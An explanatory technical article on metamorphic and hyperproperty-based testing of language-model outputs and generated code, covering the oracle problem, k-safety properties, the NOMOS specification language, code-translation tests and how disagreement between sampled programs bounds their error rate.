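# Metamorphic and hyperproperty-based testing of language-model outputs

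## The missing answer key and the idea of metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing finds errors in software, or in the output of an AI system, without requiring the tester to know any correct answers. The tester runs the system on one input, changes the input in a way that has a predictable effect on the correct answer, runs the system again and compares the two outputs. If the outputs are not related in the way correct outputs must be, at least one of them is wrong. The method dates from 1998, long before large language models such as GPT and Claude, which produce text and computer code in reply to written requests. It suits these models because people mostly ask them for things that nobody has worked out beforehand.

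Software engineers use the term test oracle for any means of deciding whether an output is correct, such as an answer key, a trusted reference program or a human expert. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term to work by William Howden in 1978. They also define an ideal oracle, the "ground truth", which always gives the right verdict, and acknowledge that it can be known only in trivial cases. The oracle problem is the difficulty of telling right outputs from wrong ones when no usable oracle exists. More effort does not always solve it. The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described a class of programs that people write to find an answer they don't have, and would not need if they had it.

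Code requested from a language model often has no answer key. Somebody describes a function in a few sentences and gets back forty lines of Python that run without crashing and produce plausible numbers. Wrong numbers are harder to notice than a crash because they look much like right ones. *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025) points out that real deployments often lack trusted implementations and ready-made test suites. Methods that depend on them are precise when a trusted reference exists, but *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (2026) calls them inapplicable when it doesn't. Plain-language applications have the same problem. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) observes that developers who use a ready-trained model need no labelled examples to build their product, so they usually have none to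 test it with.

A test consists of an input and an expected output, and if the model writes the tests too, the expected output is the hard part. *Nexus* (2025) had a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, write tests from the problem descriptions of seven benchmarks, and then identified by hand what was wrong with each faulty test. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming exercises, 89% of the errors were in the expected output and 11% in the input. Most errors on the other benchmarks were also in the expected output.

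A second problem arises if the model sees the code while it writes the tests. According to *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026), Konstantinou and colleagues found that model-written oracles tend to record what the code does instead of what it should do. In a follow-up, generating the tests from faulty code lowered the share of faults they caught from 25% to about 14%. Hiding the code does not fully solve the problem. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (Dai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a task that calls for at least as many black balls as white ones. The model's program always took equal numbers, and the formal specification that the model wrote separately made the same mistake, so it accepted the wrong program.

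### Four steps on a small graph

Metamorphic testing does not require expected outputs. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) observed that testers usually do nothing more with a test once the program has passed it, and proposed using it to build the next test. One of their examples is a program that finds shortest paths in an undirected graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges that can be travelled in both directions, each with a length. Given a graph and two nodes a and b, the program returns the length of the shortest route between them, dist(a,b). In a large graph, nobody can see at a glance whether a shorter route exists. But the shortest route must have the same length in both directions, so dist(a,b) = dist(b,a).

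*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Chen co-wrote, describes the procedure in four steps. First, the tester chooses a source input, here a graph and two nodes, possibly at random. Second, the tester transforms it into a follow-up input, here by swapping the nodes. Third, the tester runs the program on both inputs, and fourth, checks whether the two outputs satisfy the relation, here whether they are equal.

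The condition in the last step is the metamorphic relation, which correct outputs for two or more related inputs must jointly satisfy. For a function f from inputs X to outputs Y, Zheng and colleagues write it as a relation R ⊂ Xⁿ × Yⁿ over n inputs and their outputs, with n ≥ 2. Terragni splits it into two parts, Rᵢ ⇒ Rₒ, meaning that if the inputs stand in relation Rᵢ, the outputs must stand in relation Rₒ. In the example, Rᵢ is "the same graph with the two nodes swapped" and Rₒ is equality. Computer scientists call a condition on several runs at once a hyperproperty.

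A bug that Chen and colleagues planted in a shortest-path program illustrates the steps. The correct algorithm stores the length of the best route found so far to each node, and replaces that number only when it finds a shorter route. The faulty version replaces it every time. In a triangle where edge a–b has length 1, a–c has length 2 and b–c has length 5, the shortest distance from a to c is 2, along the direct edge. Starting from a, the faulty program records 1 for b and 2 for c. It visits b first, because b is nearer, then overwrites the 2 for c with 1 + 5 = 6 and returns 6. Starting from c, it reaches a at once and returns 2. The distance should be the same in both directions, so the mismatch reveals a fault without the tester having to work out either distance. An ordinary test of the route from c to a would have missed the fault, because 2 is the correct answer.

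Chen and colleagues give another relation for the same program. If the returned route from a to b passes through a node v, then dist(a,v) + dist(v,b) must equal dist(a,b). The tester needs the first output to construct the follow-up inputs. This relation also holds in directed graphs, where edges run one way and the swap relation fails. Finding a relation and seeing where it stops holding therefore requires knowing the subject well. Barr and colleagues consider the automatic discovery of relations the biggest challenge in the field. The effort is worthwhile because, as Terragni stresses, one relation can serve as the oracle for any number of automatically generated inputs.

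Passing the check is weaker evidence of correctness than failing it is of an error. A program that ignores the lengths and counts edges gives the wrong answer for a and c, but it passes because it returns 1 in both directions. It will satisfy the swap relation on every undirected graph.

### Direct answers and programs

A tester can check either a language model's direct answers or a program the model writes. In the first case, the tester describes the triangle in a prompt and asks how far it is from a to c. The source and follow-up inputs are both prompts, and every test requires a query to the model. In the second case, the tester asks the model for a program that computes distances in any graph, and can then run the program on another thousand graphs with very little compute.

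When a model writes programs, the tester can apply the relation at either of two levels. The tester can take one program and swap the nodes in its input, exactly as in 1998. The tester can also give the model a source task and a follow-up task made from it, such as the same problem in different words. The model then writes two programs, and the relation connects their behaviour.

Outputs are also easier to compare with code, because two numbers are either equal or not, while two paragraphs may differ in wording and both be acceptable. Terragni's group ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests of language tasks on three models that are now old (GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes 2) and checked 937 of the reported violations by hand. About 62% were real errors. False alarms occurred when a transformation had changed the meaning of the input or when two different answers were both acceptable.

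### What counts as correct

Dai and colleagues define correctness for code precisely. Let I be the set of valid inputs and O the set of outputs. A task is a set of permitted input-output pairs, a subset of I × O. "Multiply two numbers" contains the pair ((2,3), 6), and the distance task contains the pair ((triangle, a, c), 2). A program is a function p from I to O, which assumes that the same input always gives the same output and ignores properties such as running time. The program is correct if the pair (i, p(i)) belongs to the task for every input i. Two programs p and q are semantically equivalent if p(i) = q(i) for every valid input, even if their code looks very different. Equivalent programs are not necessarily correct, since two edge-counting programs can give the same wrong answers.

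Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can settle either property for all programs, so researchers work with samples of inputs. Valentin and colleagues ask how likely a program is to be wrong on an input drawn at random from a distribution that represents expected use. Dai and colleagues estimate equivalence by running both programs on inputs that a language model has generated, with a time limit.

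The number of correct outputs a task allows also matters. An exact task permits one correct output per input, and an inexact task permits several for at least some inputs. Dai and colleagues give "return a positive element of a given list" as an example of an inexact task. For the list 1, −1, 3, both 1 and 3 are correct, and the person asking presumably does not care which one they get. Dai and colleagues distinguish inexactness from ambiguity, where a description admits a reading its writer did not intend. "Find three distinct elements that sum to zero" is ambiguous because "distinct" could refer to the values or to their positions in the list.

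In the running example, finding the length of the shortest path is an exact task, but finding the path itself is not, because two routes may tie. Chen and colleagues therefore required only that the distance stay the same after the swap, and noted that the path may differ. Two correct programs for an inexact task need not be semantically equivalent, so a tester who demands equal outputs from them will raise false alarms.

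Problems with more than one correct output are common even in programming contests, where problem statements are more careful than most prompts. In *CodeElo*, a benchmark built on the contest site Codeforces, Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025) estimate that about 30% of problems lack a unique correct output. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) puts the share at about a quarter of its validation problems, inferred from how often correct human solutions disagreed. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), 6 of 39 problems (about 15%) from the USA Computing Olympiad needed a purpose-written checker. The share evidently varies with the source and with what is counted.

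Such a checker is a small program that tests whether an answer meets the problem's requirements. In an example from *AutoCode* (2025), the problem asks for any valid path in a graph, and the checker verifies that the submitted path is valid instead of matching it against one stored path. Checkers also allow for trivial variation, such as rounding or "YES" for "Yes". Many are unavailable outside the contest sites, and some are hard to write. Some benchmarks, such as the one in *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025), exclude problems that need a checker, so their results apply only to tasks with exact answers.

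### Repeated answers and repeated errors

A language model can answer the same question differently each time because it generates text one token (roughly a word or part of one) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over all possible next tokens. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens come up. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes programs from the same prompt that differ by as little as a renamed variable or as much as an entirely different algorithm. At temperature 0 the model should always take the most probable token, but outputs can still vary. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) records 6 to 11 different versions of the code per experiment from Claude Opus 4.6, all correct and differing only in details such as names and comments. Because differences in text are harmless in themselves, what matters to a tester is how the probability spreads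 over classes of semantically equivalent programs.

Sometimes the most common behaviour among sampled programs is wrong. Dai and colleagues sampled programs from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for a Codeforces problem about filling in the blanks of a string. Correct programs had an estimated probability of 0.07. One particular wrong behaviour, caused by failing to advance an index, had a probability of 0.23, so a vote among the samples would most likely have chosen a program with that bug.

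Errors are correlated when the same mistake recurs across separately sampled answers. The answers can then agree because they share the mistake, and taking more samples does not remove it.

Using a different model for the second answer helps only to a limited extent, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the direct answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

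Long before language models, engineers compared independently written versions of a program on the same input and let a majority decide, a practice called N-version programming. It works best if the versions fail independently, but a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 human programmers showed that they did not. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using the original specification for a missile-launch decision. They ran 48 programs on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Programs that failed on the same input did not necessarily give the same wrong output, but the researchers traced many of these shared failures to a few recurring bugs at points where the specification was hard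 or unclear. Voting still reduced the mean number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit across twelve models and 224 contest-style problems. Majority votes among five programs achieved 44% of the reliability gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs in a vote came from the same model, the figure dropped below 30%.

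## Metamorphic relations as hyperproperties

No single answer can violate the swap relation for shortest paths. If a program returns 6 for the distance from a to c, the relation holds as long as the program also returns 6 for the distance from c to a. Security researchers have long worked with requirements of this kind, because checking whether a program leaks a secret also requires comparing several runs. Their definitions let us state exactly what a finite number of metamorphic tests can show.

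Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, define a system as the set of all its possible traces, where a trace is the sequence of states that the system passes through in one run. A trace property is a set of permitted traces, and a system satisfies it if all of the system's traces belong to that set. An example is the rule that a program may not write to the network after reading a file. Each run can be checked separately, and a single run that breaks the rule is enough to show that the system does not satisfy the property.

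A hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, where each system is a set of traces. One example from Clarkson and Schneider is a service agreement that limits the mean response time over all runs to one second. Whether a two-second response is acceptable then depends on the other response times. Every trace property can be rewritten as a hyperproperty by collecting all the systems that satisfy it, but some hyperproperties, including this limit on mean response time, cannot be rewritten as trace properties.

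A safety property forbids something that becomes visible in finite time and that no later event can undo, such as the forbidden network write. A violation of a k-safety property can be shown with at most k finite traces, and every system that contains those traces also violates the property. In Clarkson and Schneider's example, a system splits a secret into k shares and can output a share in a run, but must never output all k shares across all its runs. If each run reveals one share, proving a violation takes k runs. The limit on mean response time is not a k-safety property for any k, because enough fast runs could still bring the mean down, however slow the observed runs are.

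### Why a metamorphic relation is a k-safety property

*Datamorphic Testing* (2019) uses k for the number of inputs that a metamorphic relation connects, which is the same k as in k-safety. To see why, take a deterministic program f and a relation of the form "if the inputs x₁, …, xₖ satisfy P, then the outputs f(x₁), …, f(xₖ) satisfy Q". For the swap relation, k is 2, P is the exchange of the two nodes, and Q is equality of the two outputs.

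The relation is a hyperproperty because it sorts systems by whether every choice of k runs meets the condition. If a system violates the relation, there are k runs whose inputs satisfy P and whose outputs fail Q. Each of these runs has already produced its output, so the evidence consists of at most k finite traces. Any system that contains the same runs also violates the relation, whatever else it does. The relation therefore meets the definition of k-safety. In the faulty shortest-path program, the evidence is one run that returns 6 from a to c and one that returns 2 from c to a.

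The argument also applies to relations whose follow-up inputs depend on an earlier output, such as the one that splits a returned route at a node v and adds up the two distances. In this example, P depends on the first output as well as the inputs, and a violation involves three runs, so the relation is a 3-safety property.

As stated, the relation compares only outputs, so it does not constrain runs that never finish. A tester might want to add that either both runs finish or neither does. Clarkson and Schneider show that a requirement of this form is no longer a safety condition, since a run that is still going after an hour may finish in the next minute with a matching output. In practice testers set a time limit, and a finite run can violate a requirement such as "answers within ten seconds".

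Testing can refute a k-safety property but cannot in general establish it. A program that has passed every test so far could still fail on the next pair of inputs, and there are infinitely many graphs to try. Establishing the relation for all inputs requires a proof about the code, for instance by combining k copies of the program into one and reasoning about the combined program.

A metamorphic relation is a k-safety property that all correct programs have. Not every k-safety property is a metamorphic relation, because some may have nothing to do with correct answers. In *Canonical Representations of k-Safety Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner, Haas and Torfah (2019) work through noninterference, a security policy that requires two runs with the same public inputs to show the same public outputs, whatever the secret inputs are. Two runs are therefore enough to prove a leak. But a program that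 always prints 0 satisfies the policy and is useless for almost any task.

### Two programs, inexact tasks and random answers

Dai and colleagues use the word hyperproperty for a relation between two programs, one that solves the source task and one that solves the follow-up task. Strictly speaking, a hyperproperty classifies one system at a time, but Clarkson and Schneider combine several systems into a product system, in which each trace consists of one trace from every member. Two shortest-path programs p and q then form one system, and "p(i) = q(i) for every input i" is a condition on its runs. A single run of the product can expose a difference, so k is 1 if one counts runs of the product and 2 if one counts the runs of p and q separately.

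*Finding ∀∃ Hyperbugs using Symbolic Execution* (Correnson, Nießen and colleagues, 2024) uses a logic that makes the product unnecessary, because each part of a formula can refer to the runs of a different program. A third option is to treat the language model as the system, with task descriptions as inputs and programs as outputs, so that the relation compares two runs of the model. The difficulty is then in checking Q, because the tester can usually check whether two programs are equivalent only on sample inputs.

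Inexact tasks cause a deeper problem, because no finite number of runs may be enough to refute a requirement. Suppose a program returns a shortest route and chooses at random when several routes tie. A tester might require that for every route the program can return from a to b, some run from b to a can return the same route backwards. If the program returns a–x–b, and then a hundred runs from b to a all return b–y–a, the requirement is still not refuted, since run 101 might return b–x–a.

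Correnson and colleagues call such conditions "for all, there exists" hyperproperties. To refute one, a tester needs both a run and a proof that no other run matches it. The route requirement cannot be k-safety for any k, because removing the run that returns b–x–a breaks it. Removing runs never breaks a k-safety property, since any forbidden combination among the remaining runs would already have been in the original system.

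Correnson and colleagues find violations with symbolic execution, which analyses a program using symbols in place of concrete inputs and can cover many runs at once. One part of their tool searches for a run without a match, and another encodes the claim that no match exists. This requires access to the program, so someone who can only send prompts to a model cannot use it.

A tester can often avoid "there exists" by specifying which run should match. Correnson and colleagues give the example of a vote counter with a bug that sets candidate B's total to A's total plus one whenever somebody votes for B. They require every run to have a counterpart with the two totals exchanged. Since the counter is deterministic, the obvious counterpart is the run in which every vote goes to the other candidate. A vote for A followed by a vote for B gives totals of 1 and 2. Exchanging the votes should give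 2 and 1, but this counter gives 1 and 1, so two runs reveal the bug. Metamorphic relations normally work this way, because the transformation specifies the follow-up input.

Specifying the input does not help if the output can still vary, as it can when two routes are equally good. For some inexact tasks, Dai and colleagues ask the model for a program that lists every permitted output. Checking whether a matching output exists then means searching a finite list, although the list may be wrong.

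Randomness matters even for exact tasks when a language model answers directly. For example, a model might give the distance from a to c as 2 in 90% of its answers and as 6 in the other 10%, with the same percentages from c to a. Swapping the nodes doesn't change these percentages, yet 18% of answer pairs disagree. Each disagreement proves that one of the two answers is wrong, but not that the model treats the two directions differently.

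That claim concerns distributions, and the corresponding relation is that every answer has the same probability in both directions. Clarkson and Schneider analyse a similar security policy and find that a finite set of traces can refute it if the system has finitely many states. But their traces include the probabilities, whereas a tester who sees only sampled answers has to rely on statistics. If the model gives the answer 2 in 90 of 100 samples in one direction and 70 of 100 in the other, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand experiments. That is strong evidence of a difference, but no finite sample can make it certain.

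Generated code is easier to handle here. The model may sample a program at random, but the program's text is fixed once the tester saves it. If the program is deterministic, the k-safety argument applies to it without any statistics.

### NOMOS: writing relations down and testing them

*Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) introduces NOMOS, a small language for writing k-safety properties of a trained model. A specification has three main parts: a "requires" clause that defines the admissible inputs, a block of ordinary Python code that calls the model as often as necessary, and an "ensures" clause that defines how the outputs must be related. In the notation above, the input transformation and the requires clause give P, and the ensures clause gives Q.

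One of their specifications tests models trained on the COMPAS dataset to predict whether a criminal will reoffend. More felonies should not lower the predicted risk. The specification takes a person from the data and adds a random number between 1 and 10 to their felonies, leaving everything else unchanged. The requires clause limits the new total to 20. The Python block runs the model on both versions of the person, and the model returns 0, 1 or 2 for low, medium or high risk. The ensures clause checks that the predicted risk for the version with more felonies is at least as high as for the original.

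NOMOS compiles this into a test harness, a Python program that runs the tests. The harness repeatedly draws a person from the test data, builds the second version and starts again if the requires clause fails. Otherwise it calls the model twice, checks the ensures clause and records any violation. To avoid counting the same violation twice, it compares the random choices that produced the inputs. Christakis and colleagues ran 5,000 tests for each property and averaged the results over ten repetitions.

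A neural network with 74% accuracy violated the felony property 42.9 times on average, and a decision tree with 72% accuracy violated it 3.5 times. Neither model ever violated the mirror property, that fewer felonies should not raise the predicted risk, although the two properties are essentially equivalent for any pair of people who differ only in their felonies. The results probably differ because of the pairs that the harness generated, since adding up to ten felonies creates people unlike most of those in the data. Running only the mirror test would have produced 5,000 passes for a relation that the network does not satisfy.

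Across six datasets, the models violated 24 of the 30 properties. They satisfied four of the other six because the feature that the harness changed almost never affected the prediction.

These violations are also harder to interpret than a failed swap test. Nobody knows whether an invented person with three more felonies would reoffend, so a violation is an error only for someone who accepts the expectation being tested. Christakis and colleagues let the user decide whether to accept it.

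The most elaborate example from Christakis and colleagues is a simulated moon lander controlled by a model that learned by trial and error. If the lander can land from some starting position, it should also succeed when the ground is lower, because it has more time. Firing an engine has a partly random effect, so a difference between single games from each position could be due to chance. The specification therefore plays ten games from the original position and ten from the easier one, and requires at least as many wins from the easier one. It uses the same ten random seeds for both positions so that chance does not favour either. Christakis and colleagues call this a 20-safety property because it depends on 20 games, although each game involves many calls to the model.

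Adding up the wins makes the test more lenient than comparing the games one by one. The lander may lose an easier game that it won in the harder version, as long as it makes up for the loss with another seed. The total is a rough substitute for comparing two probabilities of winning, and fixed seeds keep each test reproducible. In 5,000 tests, the lander violated the property 124.5 times on average. In the reverse test, which raised the ground and required that the number of wins not increase, the average was 3,334.5 violations.

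The violations were useful for training. Christakis and colleagues trained ten landers as usual and ten that sometimes started from positions where an earlier test had failed. For each pair of training runs, they took the version of the lander with the fewest violations from each run and compared the two. The additional starting positions reduced the number of violations in eight of the ten pairs and left it unchanged in the other two.

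With NOMOS, somebody has to think of each property and write it down. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) takes safety claims that developers have published about their models, such as a claim that a model refuses harmful requests, and turns them into tests with varied prompts. This only works for claims about visible behaviour, since prompts can't verify how a company trained its model.

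### Relations for code translation

In *Automatically Testing Functional Properties of Code Translation Models*, Eniser, Wüstholz and Christakis (2023) extended NOMOS to models that translate programs between programming languages. They tested four older models: TransCoder (2020), DOBF (2021), TransCoder-IR (2023) and StarCoder (2023). Translation is a main use of the first three, while StarCoder is a general code model. The source programs were 545 Java solutions to programming exercises, each with about ten test inputs.

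In one test, the harness renames a parameter of a Java function, which does not change what the function computes. The model translates both versions into Python. If both translations are valid Python, they must return the same values on the test inputs. This requirement is a 2-safety property of the translation model.

Eniser and colleagues test two translations, even though the Java original is available for comparison. They argue that some failures of a single translation are unavoidable, for example when the original uses a library function that has no counterpart in the other language. If the model succeeds with one version and fails with the other, the failure was avoidable.

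Of the 38 properties tested, five concern a single translation, 28 compare two and five compare three. To obtain a relation between three translations, the harness merges two functions into one, with an extra parameter that selects which of them to run. The translation of the merged function must behave like the separate translation of the selected function. Twenty-four of the 38 properties only count features of the code, such as loops, and the other 14 check whether the translations compile or what they return. Each single-translation property received 500 tests, and every other property received 2,500. The table shows the results when each model produced one translation per program. The second-to-last column gives the share of tests in which a translation returned different values from the Java original. The last column gives the share in which the translations of the original and the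 renamed function returned different values from each other.

| Model | Target language | Properties violated (of 38) | Total violations | Differs from the original | Differs after renaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransCoder | C++ | 27 | 8,663 | 51% | 8% |
| TransCoder-IR | C++ | 30 | 8,603 | 47% | 19% |
| TransCoder | Python | 30 | 5,777 | 42% | 5% |
| DOBF | Python | 31 | 5,564 | 47% | 6% |
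| StarCoder | Python | 37 | 11,213 | 59% | 17% |

All the models violated most of the properties. The totals for C++ and Python are not directly comparable, because a C++ compiler also checks types, while the Python check only tests whether the code parses. As a result, TransCoder had 6,084 compilation violations in C++ and 2,996 in Python.

The last two columns show how much a relation can miss. Translation is unusual in having a test oracle, the original program, and 42% of the tests of TransCoder's Python translations failed when checked against it. Renaming a parameter exposed a difference in only 5% of tests. In most of the other failures, the model probably made the same mistake in both translations, since most translation errors have little to do with a parameter's name.

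Eniser and colleagues also let the models produce several candidates per program with beam search, which keeps the N most probable partial outputs at each step and ends with N complete ones. A property over k translations then has Nᵏ combinations of candidates to check. NOMOS reports a violation only if every combination breaks the property. With three candidates for each of two programs, all nine pairs must fail. This is again a "there exists" condition, but the harness can check it by trying every combination.

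With three candidates, the number of violated properties fell to between 20 and 31, and total violations fell to between 1,035 and 6,611. For the renaming property in Python, violations fell from 131 to 3 for TransCoder, from 147 to 6 for DOBF and from 437 to 34 for StarCoder. Eniser and colleagues conclude that producing more candidates can improve translations. But part of the drop must come from the rule itself, since it gives a model nine chances to pass instead of one. Two candidates that return the same wrong values also count as a pass.

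The same properties can help a user who only wants one good translation. Eniser and colleagues wrote a search procedure that repeatedly queries the model at slightly different temperatures and keeps the translation that violates the fewest properties. They adapted the properties so that a violation always indicates an error in the translation of the user's own program. For renaming, the adapted property requires that if the translation of the renamed function returns the same values as the Java code, the translation of the user's function must do so too. On 100 programs, up to 20 rounds of search raised the number of translations without violations from 66 to 84 for TransCoder and from 71 to 83 for DOBF. The search optimized the same properties used to measure its success, so the share of correct translations may have risen by less.

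## What disagreement proves and what agreement does not

A failed metamorphic test proves an error if three premises hold. First, the transformation must be valid. For the faulty shortest-path program, the follow-up input must be the same undirected graph with the two nodes swapped. Second, the relation must hold between correct answers, as it does here because the shortest distance is the same in both directions. Third, the outputs must violate the relation, as 6 and 2 do. Two correct answers would be equal, so at least one of these is wrong.

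When two outputs contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the contradiction alone doesn't show which. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, illustrate the problem with two election forecasts. Suppose a language model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Anyone who wins by at least 5% also wins by at least 1%, so the larger margin cannot be more likely. Changing both forecasts to 45% removes the contradiction. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, this improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, the forecast for the smaller margin was already right, and the change makes it worse.

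If the transformation is invalid, the problems are not related in the way the test assumes. For example, a script that swaps the nodes might accidentally drop an edge, which could change the correct distance. The risk is greater when a language model writes the follow-up input. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) had GPT-4 reword forecasting questions and removed the bad versions by hand. They warn that some of the remaining pairs may describe slightly different events.

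Correct answers may also violate the relation, as they can with the swap relation in directed graphs and with equality in inexact tasks. Fluri and colleagues point out that, less obviously, this can happen when a forecast influences the event it predicts. For example, a forecast of a fuel shortage may cause panic buying that empties the petrol stations, while a reassuring forecast may prevent it. Either forecast would come true, so a difference between them need not be an error.

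Finally, the tester may be wrong that the outputs violate the relation. Ordinary computer arithmetic gives 0.6000000000000001 for 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3, but 0.6 for 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1. A correct shortest-path program that adds the same edges in opposite orders can therefore fail the swap test, unless the tester allows for rounding. Text is harder to compare. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) used a small language model to score how similar two answers were, and treated answers that scored above 0.8 as equivalent. They set their thresholds to keep 75% of the true violations in a trial sample, accepting some missed errors in return for fewer false alarms.

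A failed premise does not show that the answers are correct. It only means that the violation no longer proves an error.

### From disagreement to an error rate

For exact tasks, Valentin and colleagues showed that the disagreement rate between a model's programs sets a minimum for their error rate. They sample two programs, p and q, independently from the same model for the same task and compare their outputs on a random input x. The disagreement rate, which they call incoherence, is the probability that p(x) ≠ q(x). The error rate E is the probability that a sampled program's output on a random input differs from the correct output, f(x).

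If p(x) and q(x) differ, they cannot both equal f(x). Whenever the programs disagree, then, p is wrong, q is wrong, or both are. The probability that at least one of two events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities, a rule known as the union bound. Both programs come from the same model and the same prompt, so each is wrong with probability E, and therefore

P(p(x) ≠ q(x)) ≤ P(p(x) ≠ f(x)) + P(q(x) ≠ f(x)) = 2E.

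If two sampled programs disagree 30% of the time, the error rate is at least 15%. This follows from the union bound, which does not require errors to be independent, so it also holds for a model that often repeats its mistakes. Valentin and colleagues prove the same inequality for whole programs: the probability that two sampled programs are not semantically equivalent is at most twice the probability that a sampled program is incorrect.

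The true error rate can be far above the minimum. Suppose that on every input, the model's programs return either the correct output or one particular wrong output, and that the probability of the wrong output, E, is the same for every input. Two programs then disagree with probability 2E(1 − E). This equals 30% when E is about 18% and also when E is about 82%, because the disagreement rate does not depend on which of the two outputs is correct.

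Valentin and colleagues consider only repeated attempts at one task. The extension to a follow-up task derived here is not theirs, but it uses the same union bound. Call a transformation faulty if correct answers to the source and follow-up tasks do not stand in the required relation. Provided that the comparison of outputs is reliable, a violation can occur only if the source answer is wrong, the follow-up answer is wrong or the transformation is faulty. Therefore

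violation rate ≤ source error rate + follow-up error rate + rate of faulty transformations.

Suppose 30% of tests end in a violation and at most 6% of the transformations are faulty. The model's error rates on the original and follow-up tasks then add up to at least 24%, so at least one of them is 12% or more. The tester cannot assume that the errors are evenly divided, as with two programs for the same task. The follow-up task may be harder and account for all 24 percentage points.

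The rate of faulty transformations has to come from an audit. Yuan and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write forecasting questions related to a given question, and used a language model to filter out invalid ones. For each of three kinds of relation, they reviewed 50 of the remaining groups by hand and found no faulty ones. If a share r of the groups were faulty, the chance of finding none among 50 would be (1 − r)⁵⁰, which is 5% when r is 5.82%, so they took 5.82% as the upper limit at 95% confidence. An audit of this size is good enough when 30% of tests fail, but if only 3% fail, faulty transformations could explain every violation.

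### Why agreement is weaker evidence

The inequality gives no upper bound on the error rate. A model that always makes the same mistake, such as counting edges instead of adding up their lengths, has a disagreement rate of zero however high its error rate is.

Testing can still establish that disagreement is rare. If two programs disagree with probability at least ε, the chance that N independent comparisons all end in agreement is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. Valentin and colleagues choose N to make this no larger than a tolerated risk δ, which requires

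N ≥ log(δ) / log(1 − ε).

For δ = ε = 0.05, the formula gives 58.4, so 59 comparisons are enough. If all 59 end in agreement, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is below 5%. But estimating the rate to within five percentage points at the same confidence takes 738 comparisons, according to another of their formulas, log(2/δ)/(2ε²).

Each comparison requires a new input and a new pair of programs, so 59 comparisons use 118 programs. Running the same ten programs on thousands of inputs shows how often those ten disagree, but another ten might behave differently. Even with new programs every time, the result bounds only the disagreement rate, not the error rate.

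Cho and colleagues could measure how often outputs agreed despite an error, because their language tasks came from datasets with labelled answers. On average across their 36 relations, the relation held in about 26% of tests although the source input's answer was wrong according to its label. In another 11%, the source answer matched its label but the relation failed. These were either false alarms or errors on the follow-up input, which the labels could not reveal.

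### Sixteen models on short Python tasks

Valentin and colleagues tested the disagreement rate on 16 older models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 4 Opus. The tasks were 426 short Python exercises from the MBPP benchmark and 164 from HumanEval. For each task, they sampled ten programs at temperature 0.6 and made 1,000 inputs by altering the benchmark's test inputs. On each input, they compared two programs picked at random from the ten. They also ran the benchmark's reference program to find the real errors.

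Averaged over the models, disagreement appeared on 69% of the MBPP tasks and 66% of the HumanEval tasks where a model made errors. Models still made errors when no disagreement appeared, but at a lower mean rate: 19% instead of 30% on MBPP, and 5% instead of 11% on HumanEval.

The averages conceal large differences between models, as the HumanEval results show:

| Model | Mean error rate | Failing tasks detected | Mean error rate without disagreement |
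|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 6.3% | 30% | 6.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.1% | 28% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 70% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.4% | 92% | 2.6% |
| Mean of all 16 | 10.5% | 66% | 4.7% |

Claude 4 Opus made fewer errors than most of the models, but it repeated them across its programs. Its expected error rate was therefore almost the same on tasks where the programs showed no disagreement (6.0%) as it was overall (6.3%). For the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was 21.4% overall but 2.6% on tasks without disagreement, probably in part because its programs agreed only on the easiest tasks. Even so, a tester who trusts agreement more from a stronger model would have been misled here.

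More varied programs made the test more sensitive. With GPT-4o, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 increased the share of failing MBPP tasks detected from 54% to 81%. Sampling 50 programs instead of 10 increased that share from 72% to 81%. Increasing the number of inputs from 100 to 10,000 raised it only from 68% to 74%.

Valentin and colleagues also ranked the models by the share of tasks with no observed disagreement and by the share with no observed error. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval, where 1 would mean identical order. The researchers conclude that the disagreement rate can replace an answer key for ranking models. Disagreement tracks error more closely for rankings than for individual tasks, since a test can miss many errors and still put the models in roughly the right order. Even so, Claude 4 Sonnet had the lowest mean disagreement rate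 on MBPP, while DeepSeek R1 had the lowest mean error rate, 23% compared with Sonnet's 27%.

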